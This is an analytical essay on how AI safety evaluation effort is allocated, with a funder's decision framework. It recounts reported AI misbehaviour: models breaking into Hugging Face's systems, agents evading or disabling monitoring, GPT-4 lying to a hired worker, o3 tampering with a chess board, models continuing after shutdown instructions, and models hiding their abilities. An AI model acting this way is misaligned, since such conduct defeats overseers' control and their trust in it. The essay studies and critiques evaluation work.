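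One objection is that researchers are also rewarded for opening up new areas. The first person to build a test of some danger may get credit from everyone who builds later ones, and a crowded topic leaves less to discover. In the table's last row, equal rewards for both tasks restore the balance, and the researcher does more of each than she did with no reward. Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations in recent decades, which is consistent with the objection. In the gem-hunting experiment, too, players explored normally when only one person could profit from each mountain.

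This objection is strong against any claim that incentives always favour familiar concerns, but weaker for concerns that are hard to measure, because a researcher gets credit for opening a new area only if others accept that she found something. *PowerBench* opened a new subject and still produced a clear refusal rate. A five-year study of how AI changes the distribution of power would be at least as original, but the researcher might have nothing to publish for most of that time. Career rewards may therefore favour new concerns that are also easy to score.

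### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

Incidents can outweigh all these incentives because they create public pressure very quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A month later, OpenAI described its first response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The table separates what OpenAI reported doing from what it had only proposed or agreed to do. Nearly all of the table's content is based on the company's own statements.

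| When announced or reported | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August | Pause research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Done, then lifted case by case |
| August | Isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and other systems | Partly in place |
| August | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for the more capable models | Required |
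| 1 September | Run more cyber evaluations of Astra, a new model | Done |
| 28 September | Require structured safety documents before major training runs continue | Proposed |
| October | Test monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents | Done |
| 16 November | Let four outside organisations assess alignment and safeguards | Agreements signed, reports to come |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

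Several of these measures monitor what a model does during other work, so they aren't evaluations. OpenAI had already monitored its riskiest training runs and internal uses, but not every run with tools. The new system adds computing costs of roughly 20% of the model use it monitors, which shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for safety after the breach, but not that it increased testing.

The October work counts because it tested whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the simulated cases included attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitoring. The recorded incidents illustrate how a failure can give testers new material.

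The breach also made some testing harder because realistic cyber tests now needed stronger isolation. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, but the number of tests might still have fallen during those weeks, just as concern was rising.

Astra makes it hard to treat the breach as the sole cause. In early August, OpenAI's preliminary tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with little human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the company ran the additional cyber evaluations to follow up on its earlier assessment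 of the model, so those tests might well have happened without any incident. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also said that its wider changes weren't solely a response to the breach.

Some of the most ambitious changes are still only plans. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing major reinforcement learning runs. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation. OpenAI called full safety cases "aspirational" and was still writing the framework for them. By November, OpenAI's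 *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests among the company's safeguards for internal use of models, but the description is too general to show how many of the tests are new.

### Why outside assessors arrived

The clearest sign of new evaluation effort is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will look for evidence on four claims, as quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

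- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' aims.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

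All four projects concern models that might misbehave on their own, which is among the hardest things to measure. These projects would be difficult to explain if effort simply went wherever testing is easiest. They also show that evaluators can test a hard concern by examining training data and internal records, which outsiders normally don't see.

But several causes could explain OpenAI's outside assessments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them in September, after the breach and after its rival Anthropic had announced a similar plan. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House agreement. California sued the company in the same week as the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The breach probably contributed to the political pressure, so incidents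 and rules may not be separate explanations for the assessments.

The assessors also have less access than promised. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

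Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential details but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Telling incidents from measurability

Apollo and OpenAI were testing for scheming long before July 2026, so a rise in testing after the breach isn't enough to show that the breach caused it. A before-and-after comparison with another concern would help here too, if that concern was about as easy to measure and had no recent incident.

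How long the extra effort lasts could also help show what caused it. If the cause is news coverage, new tests should become less common as attention fades, unless another incident follows, whereas researchers should keep using a better testing tool. The comparison is imperfect because recorded incidents can themselves become lasting tools.

It is hard to tell whether a breach leads a company to add more tests by comparing OpenAI with rivals that hadn't had one, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted those rivals to check their own records. Anthropic then reported that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Since one incident can prompt a search that uncovers others, a company that looked unaffected in July may not be a good comparison by August.

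Those findings also suggest that testing can cause incidents. Cyber evaluations give capable models hacking tasks, and the models can escape if the test environment is badly isolated. A heavily tested concern may therefore have more incidents than a neglected one partly because people test it more. To judge whether incidents attract testing, researchers should count incidents from ordinary use separately from those that happened during tests.

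## Deciding where to add evaluation effort

A funder with money for a few new evaluations can choose sensibly which concerns to test, even without knowing exactly why existing effort is so uneven. It can look for a concern that gets little effort for its importance, find out what stops people from testing it, and pay to remove that obstacle. For example, a grant for a new benchmark does little good if a decent one already exists and nobody can afford to run it.

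### Finding a neglected concern

The funder should start with a fixed list of concerns and importance ratings from people who haven't seen the test counts. It should then count effort in at least two ways. Loss of control, for example, looks almost untested on the September 2026 dashboard but not in Li and colleagues' catalogue. Concentration of power looks like a safer choice, because experts rated it among the most serious risks and few tests cover it.

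A concern can also go unnoticed because it isn't on the list. Gaikwad makes this point about studies in which automated attacks found more flaws in models than human testers did, at lower cost. Those studies measured how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers chose in advance, so they can't show that human testers are unnecessary. He recommends evaluators who know settings that the developers don't. Neighbouring fields are another place to look for missing concerns, since Yu and colleagues note that research on harms to vulnerable groups is rarely used in safety evaluation.

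### Working out why nobody tests it

There are four common reasons for a gap, and each calls for a different response.

| Diagnosis | How to recognise it | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| No valid test is possible now | Safe and dangerous models would get the same result on any test that specialists can propose | Basic research, monitoring in real use, precautions that don't depend on a test |
| A test is possible but unbuilt | Specialists can describe a convincing test and estimate its cost | Building the test and checking its validity |
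| A test exists but nobody pays to run it | Published results cover only old models | Staff, computing, participants, access to models |
| People judged the concern minor | Someone considered it and ranked it low | A better estimate of its importance |

Karnofsky asks what a far more capable model would do with a real chance to take control, and no valid test of that is possible now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a less severe limit on testing, which is that some faults, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Better tests before release wouldn't help much with those faults, but a funder could pay someone to monitor agents' performance after release.

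A test that nobody has built yet is easier to deal with. For example, the gap that Li and colleagues found among memory benchmarks doesn't seem hard to fill. A researcher could tell an agent to ask before deleting files, make it summarise a long conversation, and see whether it still asks. Grants can work well in such cases. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for agent benchmarks in November 2023, and by early 2025 the British and American government institutes had used some of the resulting benchmarks to test new models before release. Its next call offered most projects between $200,000 and $5 million. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria for deciding who should build a test, since the most capable builder may not be suitable.

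The eight-week biology trial has already been designed, but someone would have to pay to repeat it on newer models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* explains why private money tends to fall short. A benchmark's producer pays the full cost of keeping it valid but captures only part of the benefit. A producer that captures a fifth of the benefit will stop spending when one more dollar would still bring the public five dollars of benefit.

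Evaluations may be limited by access to models as well as by money. Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days with a model before its release, and that testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so a funder may need to negotiate with them for testing time as well as pay for staff.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, because charitable support is unpredictable and insufficient. A law could also create steady demand for assessments. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, so this could create a lot of paid work without adding any tests of neglected concerns.

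If people judged a concern minor, the funder should find out why, and may end up agreeing with them. For AI addiction, a survey of how many users are affected would probably be more useful than another benchmark.

To tell the four diagnoses apart, a funder could ask several specialists how they would spend a million dollars and a year on a concern. Some might propose a new test, and others might rerun an old one. It would also be informative if they couldn't think of any test they would trust, or would rather spend the money on a different concern. Their answers may well differ, because a concern can have more than one obstacle.

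### The case for measurable concerns

A funder could reasonably refuse to pay for any evaluation that can't be scientifically rigorous. Many effects of AI depend on how people use it and how society responds, so a test of the model alone predicts them poorly. Complicated tests also involve more arbitrary choices than simple ones, which gives sceptics more room to suspect that the designers made those choices to get the result they wanted.

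Besides being rigorous, a good evaluation should show changes over a wide range of ability, as METR's time horizon does, because a pass-or-fail threshold is informative only when models are close to it. It should also cover something people outside the field would find worrying. Finally, somebody should know what they would do about a bad result. If nobody does, it may be better to work that out first.

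These standards favour tests of hacking or deception over tests of whether AI can automate AI research, because the latter mostly alarm people who already fear a catastrophe. But that judgement can become outdated, and OpenAI now includes AI self-improvement on its main list of risks.

Researchers who prefer measurable concerns can still study distant ones, because they can often measure a weaker or earlier form of the danger, as they do in testbeds with hurried, inexpert raters. Concrete examples like this may also persuade people who aren't convinced by abstract arguments, especially if the behaviour becomes more common as models improve.

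Measurement has a decent record of giving early warning, even of rare disasters. By December 2005, American subprime mortgages issued six months earlier already had unusually high rates of missed payments. The financial crisis of 2008 still happened, so an early warning is much less useful if nobody is ready to act on it.

### The case against relying on measurement

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that if governments act only on existing evidence, they will neglect harms that are hard to study. The paper's example is social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but the model may still use subtly different language and associations when it describes the group's members. Someone who tested only for openly harmful statements would think the problem had gone away.

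They also argue that a clean record is weak evidence against unprecedented harms. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch, nine successes in a row would happen about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues want governments to require more evidence about AI risks, and list 15 goals for doing so, such as making developers register their models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess risks. These rules govern how developers work without limiting what they may build, so Casper and colleagues think ignorance about a risk is a reason to adopt them sooner. They add that companies now have an incentive not to write dangers down, because the documents might later be used against them in court.

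The bias example partly supports the other side, because we know about the subtle biases from studies that measured them, even though they were harder to measure than insults. This suggests that a funder should demand rigour when it chooses a test, but shouldn't choose concerns by how easy they are to test, because it would then keep paying for the insult test.

This kind of rigour also exposes bad tests of popular concerns. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many benchmarks meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general ability. On such a benchmark, a model may look safer just because it is more capable.

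*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that when a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they don't know whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right way to bring it out. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

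They also reject the assumption that measurable precursors will reliably appear before dangerous abilities. Suppose a precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability, and developers test for the precursor every six months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the dangerous ability will arrive before the next test a third of the time. The two might also appear together, leaving no warning.

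This is a strong objection to treating the absence of a precursor as proof of safety, but precursors keep most of their value, because one that does show up is a good reason to act. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think evaluations can set a minimum for safeguards and give governments something concrete to coordinate around. They object to waiting for a test to fail before taking precautions.

Failing to find a danger is also some evidence against it, even if it can't establish an upper limit. Suppose there's a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 70% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. But if the model may be hiding its abilities, so that the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 18%. For misalignment, nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth,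 and that seems to be the main point of disagreement. People who think testers can usually catch a model that is hiding something will value these tests much more than people who don't.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluation organisations have the burden of proof backwards, because they let companies continue until somebody shows that a system is dangerous. This criticises how people use the results, and it makes the diagnosis more important, because a release can currently go ahead when a concern has no valid test. If developers had to demonstrate safety, the lack of a test could hold up the release.

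### An illustrative calculation

A funder can compare two concerns with a simple formula for the value of one more test per unit of money:

value = (importance × validity) / [(1 + existing tests) × cost]

Concern A has an importance of 3, and a new test of it would have a validity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. People have already built 50 tests, and one more costs 1 unit. The new test's value is (3 × 0.8) / (51 × 1), or 0.047.

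Concern B is more important, with a score of 5, but harder to test. A new test would be the third, with a validity of only 0.3 and a cost of 5 units. Its value is (5 × 0.3) / (3 × 5), or 0.10. Although this test is less valid and more expensive, it is about twice as good a use of money, and it remains the better choice as long as its validity is above about 0.14.

The lead also shrinks as the funder spends. After four more tests of B, the value of another falls to 0.043, and A becomes the better choice. (This ignores the possibility that the early tests of B make later ones cheaper or better.)

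All of these inputs are invented, and the ranking depends heavily on a few assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.047 | 0.100 | B |
| B's test has a validity of 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.033 | A |
| Only 10 of A's 50 tests still tell us anything | 0.218 | 0.100 | A |
| Value falls with the square root of (1 + existing tests) | 0.336 | 0.173 | A |
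| Each point of importance means ten times the harm | 0.047 | 6.000 | B |

Dividing by the number of existing tests affects the result most. It implies that the value of each new test falls steeply, so that the 51st test of a concern is worth 1/51 as much as the first. If A's 50 tests all repeat each other, even that may overstate the value of adding another. But if they cover different languages or kinds of user, dividing by the square root of the number of tests might be more accurate.

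It's also a mistake to count saturated tests, which are no longer informative. If fewer than 23 of A's 50 tests are still informative, A is the better place to add effort.

The importance scale can outweigh every other factor in the formula. If the points measure harm directly, B's score of 5 makes it less than twice as important as A, which scores 3. If each point stands for ten times as much harm, B is a hundred times as important as A, and the funder should choose it even if the test is very poor. Anyone who uses a formula like this needs to define the points before scoring anything.

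The formula also treats a test with half the validity as half as useful, but a weak test can be worth nothing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a more careful method to decide how much a business should spend on trying out AI. The method caps spending at the value of perfect information, then calculates what the particular experiment would be worth.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $100 million of harm, and a safeguard that prevents all of that harm costs $10 million. Without a test, the developer should buy the safeguard, because the expected harm is $20 million. With a perfect test, the developer would buy it only if the model is dangerous, at an average cost of $2 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $8 million, which is the most any test can be worth.

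The test that catches 70% of dangerous models is worth $2.6 million. After a clean result, the expected harm is about $7 million, so the developer can skip the safeguard. The test that catches 10% is worth nothing, because the expected harm after a clean result is still about $18 million and the developer should buy the safeguard anyway. In this example, a test has to catch more than about 56% of dangerous models to be worth anything.

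### How weak tests do harm

A weak test can do harm if people believe it. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* treats evaluations as a way to direct scarce money and researchers towards the most serious threats. If an evaluation exaggerates one threat, it takes resources away from others.

Summerfield and colleagues recount the history of attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and stories like this convinced many people that apes could use language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist, had hoped to prove the same thing with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. After he published, funders abandoned the field.

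Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some work on AI scheming. A famous story has GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, since the model couldn't. In a study of models cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones. (The o3 model also tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, so the finding about that model seems sound.)

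Better controls would often take little effort to add. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report when it carries on. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving models equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If a model wavers just as often over dessert, the shutdown result may only show that it handles contradictions badly.

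Some researchers reply that striking demonstrations bring money and talent into the field, and that this outweighs the distortion. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* concedes that the net effect is probably positive if one looks only at those two things, but adds that exaggeration damages the field's credibility, that the new money tends to stay with the demonstrated threat, and that poor tests make it hard to tell whether any solution works.

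Whether the demonstration helps depends on where the money goes. Suppose a field has a budget of 100, with 20 for scheming and 80 for everything else. A frightening demonstration of scheming attracts 30 in new funding and shifts 20 to scheming from other concerns. The total budget rises to 130, but funding for everything except scheming falls from 80 to 60. That's good if scheming was badly neglected, and bad if the demonstration misled people about how likely scheming is.

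Popular tests can steer effort for years. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that a successful benchmark guides research, and plausibly also influences what funders pay for and which failures regulators watch. Keeping the questions secret is only a partial remedy. In their simulation of an AI market, secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis to check in the real world.

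Not every demonstration needs elaborate controls. One clear case may be enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that models tend to do it, researchers need to count how often it happens and compare that with a control condition. A funder could therefore require that part of the grant for a quick demonstration go to a controlled follow-up, and wait for those results before rating the concern as more important.

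### Forecasting which concerns will gain tests

A funder that thinks it knows why a concern is neglected should be able to predict whether that concern will get more evaluation. It can test this by writing down, before making any grants, the probability that each concern will gain at least three new public benchmarks within a year. It should record the list of concerns, where to look for benchmarks, the closing date, and how to count a benchmark that covers two concerns. It should also specify what evidence of validity a benchmark needs in order to count, because otherwise three hastily written questionnaires would meet the threshold.

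A year later, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should do the counting. The Brier score then measures the forecasts' accuracy as the average, across concerns, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

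The table compares two imaginary forecasters using invented outcomes. One thinks ease of measurement determines which concerns get tests, and the other thinks importance does.

| Concern | Forecast from ease | Forecast from importance | Gained three benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Loss of control | 30% | 80% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 10% | 70% | No |
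| Deskilling | 10% | 30% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.112** | **0.182** | |

The forecaster who relied on ease wins. But if concentration of power had gained its three benchmarks, the scores would have been 0.272 and 0.102, and the other forecaster would have won easily. With so few concerns, one surprise can reverse the result, so it's better to use the whole list and repeat the exercise for several years. Both forecasters should also beat a simple rule, such as predicting that each concern will gain as many benchmarks as it did the year before.

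The funder's own grants can make its forecasts come true, so it should record two probabilities for any concern it might support, one assuming it makes the grant and one assuming it doesn't. If it has several equally good proposals and can't afford them all, it could choose among them by lottery. The number of tests gained by the concerns that lost would be a rough estimate of how many the winners would have gained without the money.
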